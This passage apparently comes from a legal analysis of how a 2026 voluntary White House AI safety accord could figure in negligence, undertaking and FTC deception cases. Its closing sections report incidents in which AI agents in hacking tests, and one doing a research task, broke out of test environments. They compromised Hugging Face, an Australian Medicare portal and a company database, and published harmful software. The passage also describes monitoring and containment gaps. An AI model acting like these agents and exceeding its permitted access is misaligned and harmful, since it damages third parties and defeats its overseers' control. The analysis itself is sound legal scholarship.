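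There is less evidence of internal teams that check the controls. In 2024 Anthropic set up a team to stress-test its own alignment methods and evaluations, and OpenAI's framework assigned an internal Safety Advisory Group to review safeguards. Google has internal councils that review its models. Public documents from Meta, Nvidia and xAI seem to describe pre-release reviews more than standing teams that test whether controls work. Large companies often have such teams without publicising them, so a plaintiff would probably need internal documents and testimony to show how common they are.

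External checks are common, but most examine models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since at least 2023. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests models. Nolan reported that in July 2026 the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards.

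Such tests can show what a model can do, but the accord's third layer proposes auditing a company's controls, which is a different task. Anthropic's arrangement with embedded evaluators comes closer to such an audit, but one company's arrangement is not an industry custom, and the public record for Nvidia and xAI is particularly sparse.

OpenAI has the clearest precedent for the board committee. In September 2024 it turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with the power to delay a release. Anthropic has a trust that elects some of its directors, but the trust is not a board committee. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia have audit committees of independent directors, as stock exchanges require. An audit committee could take on the role the accord gives the board committee, but to show that it had,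 a plaintiff would need evidence that it receives reports from the people who run and audit the AI controls.

No signatory appears to have announced since September that it has all four layers in place. This does not suggest bad faith, because ten weeks is a short time to appoint an auditor and complete a first audit. But it does mean that in a lawsuit over events in late 2026, the accord would be decent evidence that developers customarily have internal controls and poor evidence that they customarily have the other layers. It could quickly become stronger evidence if the companies carry it out, because a plaintiff could then combine the text with proof of practice.

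### Six companies and an industry

A defendant might also object that six companies are not an industry. The answer depends on how the court defines the industry. Thousands of companies build AI products, and the signatories are a tiny fraction of them. Far fewer companies train frontier models, and the signatories include most of the best-known ones in the United States, although Nvidia is mainly a chip maker. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign, and neither did the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose open-weight models Nolan described as uncomfortably close to the American frontier.

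Under *Trimarco* a custom need not be universal, and a court could reasonably treat American developers of frontier models as the relevant business. The main difficulty is probably how the companies came to sign, rather than how many signed. A custom is persuasive largely because many firms have separately tried a precaution, paid for it and kept it. These six companies signed the same document on the same day, at the request of a president with considerable power over their business. Their signatures are weaker evidence of custom than if each company had hired an auditor on its own initiative.

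Large companies may also have commercial reasons to favour costly precautions. A fixed expense that is trivial for Google could keep a small competitor out of the market. In August 2026 the White House discussed a separate arrangement with leading developers, under which the government may review a model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan reported that smaller and open-source laboratories feared such frameworks could entrench closed models with government approval. A defendant could raise the same suspicion about the accord. The suspicion would be more convincing with evidence that the four layers cost a great deal and prevent little, since a precaution can be sensible even if its supporters profit from it.

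### "Robust" and the cases on chemical companies

Courts have considered an industry programme with similarly general wording. Responsible Care is a voluntary safety programme run by the US chemical industry's trade association, whose members pledge to follow guiding principles and codes of management practice. The association told members that they had to use their own judgement in applying the codes, and that there were no "right" answers. Biddle and colleagues describe two cases in which plaintiffs tried to use the programme against a member.

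In *Lescs v. Dow Chemical* (1999), the plaintiff relied on statements such as a commitment to make health, safety and environmental considerations a priority. A federal appeals court said the language "paints with a broad brush" and held that the plaintiff had to show a breach of "a recognizable standard". In *Robbins v. Eastman Chemical* (1995), the plaintiff used Responsible Care documents to argue that the company had to unload a chemical in a particular way. A federal trial court in Alabama found that the documents imposed no duty to use any particular technique and showed only that Eastman and other manufacturers were studying a wide range of safety questions.

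Neither decision binds other courts. *Lescs* is unpublished, which limits its value as precedent, and *Robbins* comes from a single trial judge. But their reasoning would be a problem for a plaintiff who relied on "robust internal controls". "Robust" is a term of praise, and a court could treat it the same way the judges treated making safety a priority.

The cases do less damage to the claim of a plaintiff who complains that a whole layer was missing. But a company can have an outside auditor and still be poorly checked, because the accord does not define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gave the example of an evaluator who helped design the controls, accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report.

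Desai's point is sound, although she runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments and could gain business from stricter rules for auditors. A defendant with such an evaluator could tell a jury that it had the external check the accord calls for, and the plaintiff would need a source other than the accord to show that the check was inadequate.

### Standards from the companies' meetings

The regular meetings the signatories promised could eventually produce that source. Desai suggested minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work. If the signatories agreed on rules like these, an expert could compare a defendant's audit with them point by point. The rules would be better evidence if other developers, users and independent researchers could comment on drafts, as recognised standards bodies usually require.

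The companies' lawyers may prefer to keep the results general. Biddle and colleagues advised trade associations to present their standards as guidance only, to consider stating that the standards create no new liability, and to prefer the words "guidelines" or "principles" to "standards". Their example was the National Spa and Pool Institute, a trade association that published voluntary safety standards for pools and diving boards. A 16-year-old broke his neck diving into a pool that met those standards from a board the institute had approved, and in *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000) a Washington court held the institute responsible for failing to act on studies showing the danger. The institute filed for bankruptcy protection in August 2002, at least partly because of a series of such claims.

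The signatories have other reasons for caution. Competitors who agree on technical rules risk violating antitrust law unless the benefits to competition are substantial, as Biddle and colleagues also warned. Rivals would need legal advice before writing down a common minimum period for pre-release model testing. But the companies also have some reason to be specific, because vague guidance gives a careful developer little to cite in its own defence.

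More precise standards may come from elsewhere first. Desai reported that AIUC, the startup whose audit framework Deutscher mentioned, and the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, have partnered on a combined service. It pairs AIUC's certification with SOC 2, a widely used examination of a company's controls over matters such as security, and includes quarterly technical tests, the kind of detail the accord lacks. However, the service is for AI agents, so a court would need expert evidence before applying it to how a laboratory trains a frontier model.

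### Large rivals and foreign developers

A developer that never signed the accord may still have to answer evidence based on it. Both Restatements call for comparing a developer with others in "like circumstances", and signing a document does not make a model more or less dangerous. A large US company that trains a model as capable as Anthropic's, sells it to similar customers and can afford the same precautions is in much the same position as one that signed. If the four layers became customary, a court would have little reason to expect less of that company. The company could instead try to show that its own methods were as good, for example with results from equally severe tests.

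The same standard would apply to a Chinese developer whose model injured someone in the United States, but the plaintiff might find it hard to bring the company before a US court or to collect damages.

A court can also require more care from a particular developer than the custom does, whether or not the developer signed the accord, because reasonable care depends partly on what the developer knew. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were public by September 2026, so any company testing an agent's hacking abilities after that date should know that models sometimes get out of test environments.

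### Small laboratories

Small developers are likely to argue that they cannot afford the four layers. As a general rule, US courts do not lower the standard of care because a defendant has little money, much as they do not lower it for beginning drivers. A small laboratory has a better argument if its model creates less risk. Under the *Carroll Towing* test, a full external audit may be worthwhile for a model that can attack computer networks but not for one that sorts photographs.

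Desai favours a similar approach to designing standards. She wrote that expectations should match the risks, and that an assessment process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market. Small firms would also need to adapt some measures. A startup with three directors, two of them founders, cannot form a meaningful independent committee, but it could ask an outside adviser to review its test results before a release. If a small laboratory did train a frontier model, its size would be a much weaker reason for taking fewer precautions, because the people at risk would need the same protection.

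### Publishers of open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so others can run it on their own computers. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer usually cannot see how that person uses the model or take it back. The accord's call for monitoring during deployment is therefore hard to apply to such a model, and a court should not expect a developer to do something impossible.

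But being unable to fix a mistake after release is a reason to take more care beforehand. A company that can shut down a dangerous service within an hour may reasonably accept some uncertainty that an open-weight publisher should not. The publisher also could not easily dismiss the accord as meant only for closed models, since Meta and Nvidia both signed it and have published open weights.

Open-weight developers might cite the August review framework in their defence, since Nolan reports that sources familiar with it indicated that it left out open-weight models. The omission is weak evidence about reasonable care. The administration has not published the framework, which concerns government review rather than a company's own controls. The omission could as easily reflect the difficulty of reviewing open-weight models, or a judgement about national security, as a view that they need fewer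 precautions.

### Companies that only deploy models

Most businesses that use AI don't train frontier models. A hospital, for example, may buy access to one to summarise patients' records. According to Mascellino, the four layers are for companies "training and deploying frontier models". A plaintiff might argue that the hospital is deploying one, but the phrase more naturally describes a developer that does both, and a hospital cannot monitor a model during training.

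Hurwitz and Lu found that the cases often raise the question of whom a standard addresses. The classic example is a plaintiff who tries to use federal workplace rules, which were written for employers, against a manufacturer. The accord raises the same problem in reverse if a plaintiff offers rules for developers against a customer. The practice of similar hospitals would be much better evidence of what the hospital should have done, including how its staff checked the summaries and what access it gave the model.

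The accord could still affect deployers through what they ask of their suppliers. Desai wrote that executives choosing AI vendors need to know who performed an assessment, which safeguards it covered and what it left out. If hospitals generally began to ask for that information before buying a model, a hospital that didn't would depart from its own industry's custom.

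## What a company's signature adds

The six companies that signed the accord are probably in a slightly worse position in court than rivals that did not, even though a large developer may have to meet the same standard of care either way. In a negligence case, a plaintiff can use the signature against the company, which will find it harder to argue that the four layers were impractical. A public pledge alone is unlikely to create a new legal duty. A company takes a larger risk if it later falsely tells customers that it follows the accord, because that statement may break consumer protection law even if nobody is hurt.

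### The signature as a statement by the company

Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts an opposing party's own statements from the ban on hearsay. For a company, these include statements by anyone it authorised to speak on the subject, and statements by employees about matters within their jobs. A document on safety controls that a chief executive signs for the company easily qualifies. Few judges would doubt Musk's authority to speak for xAI, though the company might object that he signed only as its founder.

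The exemption works only against the party that made the statement. A plaintiff could use it to offer Google's signature against Google, but not against Microsoft, which did not sign. Google also could not use the exemption to offer its own signature as proof that it takes safety seriously.

The company can still explain what it meant. Duball quotes Zuckerberg telling reporters after the White House meeting that the accord "is a start", so Meta's lawyers could present it as a plan for gradual improvement. That argument would be fairly convincing after an accident in October 2026 but much weaker after one in 2029.

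The signature is most useful to a plaintiff in showing that a precaution was feasible. If one of the company's executives testifies that outside audits are useless or too expensive, the plaintiff's lawyer can ask why the company promised to have one. A company that never signed can make these arguments more easily, although it would have to explain why six rivals thought otherwise.

The signature does less to show what a company knew. Developers that did not sign also knew of the accord, and its general list of threats does not show that a company knew of a fault in a particular model. Internal warnings are much better evidence of that. Duball, citing The New York Times, reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face breach. A plaintiff who obtained the emails behind that report would hardly need the accord to show what OpenAI knew.

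### Internal rules that exceed reasonable care

Courts have more experience with companies' internal rules than with public pledges, and the two raise a similar problem. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the garden section of an Indiana store. The jury saw Wal-Mart's manual, which told employees how to deal with spills. The trial judge instructed the jurors that violations of the manual tended to show the degree of care that Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary care. The jury awarded Wright $420,000 after a reduction for her share of the fault.

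The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because of the instruction. A store may write strict rules for reasons unrelated to safety, such as keeping the floor attractive to customers, or choose to be more careful than the law requires. The instruction also directed the jury to Wal-Mart's own opinion of ordinary care, although the test is objective. A company does not raise the standard by believing that more care is necessary, just as the farmer in *Vaughan v. Menlove* could not lower it by relying on his own judgement.

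New York's courts go further. In *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992), a shooting victim sued the store that had sold the ammunition. The state's highest court wrote that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself, and is not even evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. It applied this principle in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), in which a man returning to his seat after the lights went down fell onto a woman in the audience and injured her. The opera house had a guideline that ushers should light the way for latecomers with flashlights. The court held that the guideline went beyond ordinary care, so the failure to follow it did not help the woman's case.

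The New York rule is somewhat circular. A judge has to decide what reasonable care requires before deciding whether the internal rule exceeds it, but the plaintiff wanted to use the internal rule to help show what reasonable care requires. A judge can decide what reasonable care requires in a theatre, where most people have a fair idea of what ushers should do. It would be much harder with a test environment for AI agents.

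California is more favourable to plaintiffs. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, the state's Supreme Court held that an employer's safety rules are admissible as evidence of what due care requires. It reasoned that such rules reflect an informed judgement that a precaution is workable. A jury can still find that the employer took reasonable care despite breaking its own rules.

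A signatory could not easily argue, as Wal-Mart did about tidy floors, that its commitments served a purpose other than safety, because the four layers are plainly safety measures. It could say instead that it signed mainly to stay on good terms with the president, though few companies would want to make that argument to a jury.

The accord is less detailed than a manual. Wal-Mart's employees had instructions for a wet floor, whereas a signatory has agreed to "robust" controls. The documents each company writes to carry out the accord will be more like the manual. If a developer's own procedure calls for six weeks of security tests and its staff stop after two, a plaintiff will probably rely more on the procedure than on the accord.

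### Whether liability would discourage promises

The Indiana court also had a policy reason for its decision. If a company that promises more than the law requires can lose a lawsuit for falling slightly short, while a competitor that promised nothing cannot, lawyers will advise their clients to promise less. The public might then lose precautions that companies would otherwise have taken.

Letting jurors hear about a company's signature could discourage companies from signing, but the risk is easy to overstate. A developer that promises nothing still has to take reasonable care, so refusing to sign protects it less than it might expect. Companies also benefit from making public promises. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. If developers benefit politically from promising to police themselves, it seems fair for jurors to hear about the promise.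 The judge could instruct jurors that the accord has no legal force, so that they don't treat an ambitious goal as a legal requirement.

So far, legal risk does not seem to have stopped developers from making pledges. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles on responsible AI development. Negotiations on them began about a week after the White House signing and were still under way when WilmerHale warned clients about voluntary commitments. This is modest evidence, since one large verdict that relied on a pledge could quickly change what company lawyers advise.

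### Voluntary undertakings

Tort law does not usually require people to protect strangers from dangers they did not create. But in *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), Judge Cardozo wrote that someone who chooses to act, even without pay, may have a duty to act carefully. A plaintiff might argue that the signatories took on this duty when they promised to monitor and audit their models.

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* deals with harm to the person receiving the help in section 323 and with harm to third parties in section 324A. Sections 42 and 43 of the *Restatement (Third)* are the current versions. Under all of them, the defendant must have undertaken a service for someone else, and must have known, or had reason to know, that the service would reduce a risk of physical harm. The plaintiff must also prove at least one of these conditions:

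- The defendant's lack of care increased the risk beyond what it would have been without the undertaking.
- Someone relied on the defendant to take care. For harm to a third party, reliance by either the third party or the person receiving the service is enough.
- The defendant took over a duty that someone else owed to the injured person. This condition applies only to harm to third parties.

A company that signed the accord and then did nothing might not have undertaken a service. The *Restatement (Second)* left open whether a promise is enough if the defendant never starts to perform it. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a promise that somebody relied on seems more likely to count as an undertaking. The company could also object that controlling its own models is part of running its business rather than a service to anyone else.

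It is difficult to prove that breaking a promise increased a risk. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a property developer had agreed to install traffic signals at an intersection as a condition of building approval. Before the signals were working, a man was injured in a collision there. The California Supreme Court held that the delay had not increased the danger, because the intersection was as dangerous as it had been before the promise. Likewise, if an AI developer promises to have a model checked by an external auditor and doesn't, the model is no more dangerous than if the developer had promised nothing.

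Similar cases concern trade bodies that write safety standards. Verbruggen (2019), in *Tort Liability for Standards Development in the United States and European Union*, discusses *Rountree v. Ching Feng Blinds* (2008). After a girl strangled in the inner cord of a window blind, her parents argued that an industry association's safety standard was inadequate. A federal court in Alaska held that a better standard might have reduced the risk, but that a poor one had not increased it. The court still left the association open to some liability, because the association had controlled the wording of the warning and had set out to protect young children.

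Most members of the public would also have trouble showing that they relied on the accord. In *Sizemore v. Georgia-Pacific* (1996), a family injured in a house fire blamed a trade association's fire standards for plywood panelling, but they had learned of the association only after the fire. A hospital patient hurt by an AI agent has probably never read the accord. The hospital's reliance could strengthen the patient's claim if the developer's promise of external audits had led the hospital to buy the AI product and skip its own tests.

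Even a successful argument on these points would often add little, because a developer already has an ordinary duty of care when, for example, its own agent breaks into a hospital's network. An undertaking could matter more if a criminal used a model to plan a chemical attack. The developer would probably argue that it had no duty to control a stranger, and the plaintiff could answer that the developer had taken on the task of monitoring for chemical threats. The duty would extend only as far as that task, as Verbruggen notes of the standards cases, and the plaintiff would still have to show reliance or increased risk.

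The signatories might also take on duties as a group through their regular meetings on standards. Courts have usually declined to hold a standards body responsible for a manufacturer's product if the body could not make manufacturers follow its standards. Since the accord gives no signatory power over another, Google is unlikely to owe a duty to someone injured by an Anthropic model.

That could change if the companies began to inspect one another. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), a patient had contracted HIV from a transfusion. The association set standards for blood banks, inspected its members every year and accredited them. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the association owed patients a duty of care. The association had to pay more than $400,000 for failing to recommend a test that might have kept contaminated blood out of the supply.

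A California appeals court rejected *Snyder* in a similar case, *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1999). Scientists had not agreed on which tests worked, and the court feared that liability would discourage debate about safety. Researchers have not agreed on how to test frontier models either, so California judges may be reluctant to penalise the signatories for choosing the wrong methods.

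External auditors may face more risk from this doctrine than the companies that hire them, because auditors perform a service for someone else. Verbruggen describes *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher*, in which a fire extinguisher exploded after the testing organisation Underwriters' Laboratories had approved its design. A federal court in Delaware found that the approval had "unquestionably" helped the manufacturer sell its extinguishers. An AI developer that released a model because an auditor had carelessly approved its controls would have relied on the auditor in much the same way.

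### False claims to follow the accord

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and it matters to their choices. The company need not have meant to mislead anyone.

How much trouble a signatory could get into depends on what it tells the public. "We support the White House accord" is true of any company that signed in good faith. "We are committed to external audits" is hard to call false because the accord has no deadlines, but it could become misleading if years passed and the company never looked for an auditor. "An independent auditor checks our safety controls" is a statement of fact, which is deceptive if there is no such auditor and customers care whether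 there is one.

*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a response to earlier White House pledges, argues that the FTC can enforce voluntary promises. The agency has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes for transferring personal data from Europe, and has challenged false claims to follow advertising industry codes. The FTC judges a claim by the overall impression it gives an ordinary consumer, so vague wording protects a company less than it would in a contract dispute.

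In one of those advertising cases, Google paid $22.5 million in a 2012 settlement, but the penalty was for violating an earlier FTC order. For a first deceptive statement, the agency usually obtains an order that forbids the conduct and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the agency has also had fewer ways to recover consumers' money.

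Negligence means taking too little care, but a company can deceive people with a misleading claim even if its models are safe. Suppose a company has an excellent internal testing team but no outside auditor, and advertises that it follows the whole accord. A jury might well find that it took reasonable care, but the FTC could still act against the advertisement. A company that never claimed to follow the accord cannot have deceived anyone about doing so.

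Injured people cannot sue under the FTC Act, and an order against false advertising does not compensate a patient for an injury. State consumer protection laws give state attorneys general powers very similar to the FTC's, and some attorneys general are already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. Many of those laws also allow private lawsuits, though California's main statutes require private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over.

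The First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than advertising, so a signatory might argue that the accord is political speech. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had defended conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters, and the court held that state false-advertising law could apply because the company was making factual claims about its own business to an audience that included customers. The parties settled in 2003 after the US Supreme Court declined to decide the case. Signing a document at the White House is less like advertising than Nike's letters were, but the defence would be very weak for a company that repeated the pledge on a sales page.

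### The FTC's position on AI agents

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that companies are responsible for what their AI agents do. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson told a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that nobody would blame a tool for doing what someone told it to do. He criticised language that makes agents sound human, which he saw as an attempt to shield companies from liability. He did not call for new laws, and thought the government should first find out whether product liability and consumer protection law are enough.

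In 2024, as an FTC commissioner, Ferguson dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He objected to punishing the developer of a general tool for how other people might misuse it. The FTC cancelled the order at the end of 2025. His dissent is compatible with his later position, because the Rytr case concerned what customers might do with a tool, while in the 2026 incidents the developers' own agents broke into other companies' systems.

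The FTC is now investigating some of the signatories. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, noted that this was one day after the accord was signed. However, the investigation had begun in the summer, so the accord cannot have prompted it. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites an ABC News report that the agency was looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts. In mid-October the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

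Zweifel-Keegan wrote that the FTC can also enforce commitments like those in the accord. This legal reading of the agency's powers is probably correct, but Ferguson does not seem to have said it. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball pointed out that the list omitted the FTC.

The FTC has at least shown an interest in what AI companies imply about their products. In 2026 it sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which distorting an AI system's answers for undisclosed ideological ends could count as deceiving consumers. The proposal relies on "explicit and implicit representations" about what AI systems can do. It doesn't address safety audits, but the same approach would cover a company that implied its models had passed an independent check.

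### The 2023 White House commitments

Five of the accord's six signatories, all but xAI, had made similar AI safety promises at the White House three years earlier. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists the eight that joined that September, including Nvidia. The companies agreed, among other things, to test products internally and externally before release and to safeguard against cyberattacks and insider threats.

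The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) found no enforcement terms in the announcement, but warned that the FTC could act under Section 5 of the FTC Act against a company that broke its public commitments.

No court or agency is widely known to have based a decision on the 2023 commitments. Plaintiffs may have mentioned them in complaints, but they often have firmer legal grounds. For example, Duball reports that a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach alleges a violation of California's statute on unauthorised computer access. The lack of a prominent ruling is a reason to doubt that the accord alone will transform litigation. It is weak evidence, though, because three years is a short time for an injury to occur and a lawsuit to reach judgment, and the FTC came under new leadership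 in January 2025.

The older commitments may still be useful in court. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any released by July 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They would therefore cover the frontier models of 2026. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. A defendant could argue that California's law on frontier models has replaced the commitments, at least in part, but a plaintiff could answer that the law does not require the same external testing.

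Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the 2026 accord. A plaintiff suing either company over an untested model could not offer the accord as the company's own statement, but could offer the company's 2023 promise of external testing.

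## Proving breach and causation from the four layers

A plaintiff who gets the accord before a jury still has to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. Several AI agents got into other organisations' computers in 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually frank accounts of what happened. Those accounts suggest that a plaintiff could fairly easily connect poor monitoring to an injury, but would struggle to connect a missing board committee to one.

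### The 2026 incidents

The most serious break-in was at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents taking an internal test of hacking ability reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July and added a week later that the models had also got into four accounts on other services.

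Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. But the company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists.

In June, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicine, so this was not a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the break-in happened on 19 June, that OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, and that OpenAI emailed the Australian authorities on 10 September. The agent retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or other personal information.

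After OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, the earliest from April. In one, a Claude model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model put harmful software online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the third, a model compromised a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reported a further case in September.

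Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. Its model made unauthorised changes to the other company's systems, according to Nolan. In a letter that month, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment, its detection of unusual behaviour, and how it decided to reduce a model's safeguards for testing. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask for documents on the same subjects.

None of these accounts mentions an injured person. The known harm is exposed data and credentials, altered systems, and the cost of investigating and cleaning up.

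### The *Carroll Towing* test

*United States v. Carroll Towing* was partly about a failure of monitoring. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a pier in New York Harbor with a cargo of flour. The barge broke away after a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines. It hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. If he had been aboard, he would have found the leak and called to nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat.

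Judge Hand held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during working hours, because the harbour was busy and barges often broke loose. The court therefore reduced the owner's damages for the sinking, but not for the collision, which the bargee's absence had not caused.

Under Hand's formula, omitting a precaution is careless if the precaution's burden is less than the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose an external audit costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a damaging intrusion from 4% to 1.5%.

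- If an intrusion would cause a loss of $100 million, the audit prevents 0.025 × $100 million, or $2.5 million, of expected harm. That is more than the audit costs, so reasonable care requires it.
- If the loss would be $60 million, the audit prevents only $1.5 million of expected harm, and the test does not require it.

The result changes at a loss of $80 million, and two honest experts could easily disagree about whether the loss from an intrusion is above or below that figure.

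Besides the auditor's fee, the burden of an audit includes engineers' time, and the audit may delay a release. When OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face breach, it acknowledged doing so "at the cost of research velocity". Courts count burdens like these, but a company that exaggerates them can expect questions about how quickly it accepted them after an accident.

Plaintiffs may be tempted to use the largest possible loss. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups drafted against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, quotes industry leaders on the risk of human extinction. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If the loss were $1 trillion, a precaution that lowered its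 probability by one in 100,000 would be worth $10 million, so almost any safety measure would pass the test.

A court is unlikely to accept that reasoning in a case about stolen data, because the injury has to be the kind of harm that made the conduct careless. If an audit was worth its cost only because it might prevent a biological attack, a company whose files an agent copied could not base its claim on the lack of an audit. It would need to show that the audit was worth its cost as protection against intrusions.

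### Carelessness that makes no difference

Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Civil Code section 1714.46, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The question is less settled elsewhere, and *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains legally open.

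Developers can still dispute causation under the California section. The plaintiff has to prove that the injury probably would not have happened if the company had taken the missing precaution, and figures that prove carelessness may not prove this. In the invented example, the audit would have prevented 2.5 of every 4 intrusions, or 62.5%, so it probably would have prevented any particular intrusion. Suppose instead that the audit lowers the chance of an intrusion from 4% to 2.5% and that the loss would be $200 million. The audit then prevents $3 million of expected harm for $2 million, so skipping it is careless. But it would have prevented only 37.5% of intrusions, so a victim with no other evidence would lose.

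Some states let patients collect partial damages when a doctor's carelessness deprived them of a chance of recovery that was below 50%. Courts have mostly limited that rule to medical cases.

Nobody has real percentages for AI audits, and judges prefer evidence about the particular accident. In *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), three men attacked a delivery worker at an apartment complex. The owners knew of frequent crime there and had no guards on duty by day. Her expert believed that better security would have prevented the attack. The California Supreme Court rejected her claim because nobody had identified the attackers, who might have been tenants whom a locked gate would not have kept out. A plaintiff suing over a missing AI safeguard similarly needs to show how the agent got out and why the safeguard would have stopped it.

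### Internal controls

The evidence on internal controls would come from the developer's network settings, logs, alert rules and on-call rota. A control is missing if, for example, nobody checked that a test environment was closed to the internet, and hollow if software records everything an agent does but nobody looks at the record until weeks later.

Anthropic described something close to this second problem in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), where it acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had finished. Anthropic wrote in its July account that checking internet access beforehand and monitoring in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

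Monitoring is easier to connect to an injury than the other layers because it acts directly on the agent and gives a jury times to compare. An expert can show when the agent first did something alarming, when an alert would have gone out, and when the harm occurred. OpenAI has supplied most of that comparison for Hugging Face. It wrote that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, and a day is plenty of time to stop a test.

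The same comparison could defeat a claim over the software that one of Anthropic's models published. Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding a problem, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30. Together, those periods add up to an hour, which is how long the harmful software was online. The victim of a similar incident would have to show that an alert would have come while the model was still preparing, or that a careful company would have used a monitor that blocks such actions automatically.

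An alert is also useless if nobody acts on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. The responders traced it to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised them that they need not stop the run. That decision may be the strongest evidence of carelessness in the public record, since pausing one test is a small burden.

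It is harder to prove that failing to stop the June run caused the harm at Hugging Face. OpenAI took the compromised software offline on 5 July, made some fixes and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about. OpenAI could argue that stopping the June run would only have led it to make the same fixes earlier. The plaintiff would have to prove that a careful company, having seen what its agents were trying to do, would have suspended all such tests until it had a much safer place to run them. That argument is reasonable, but a jury could reject it.

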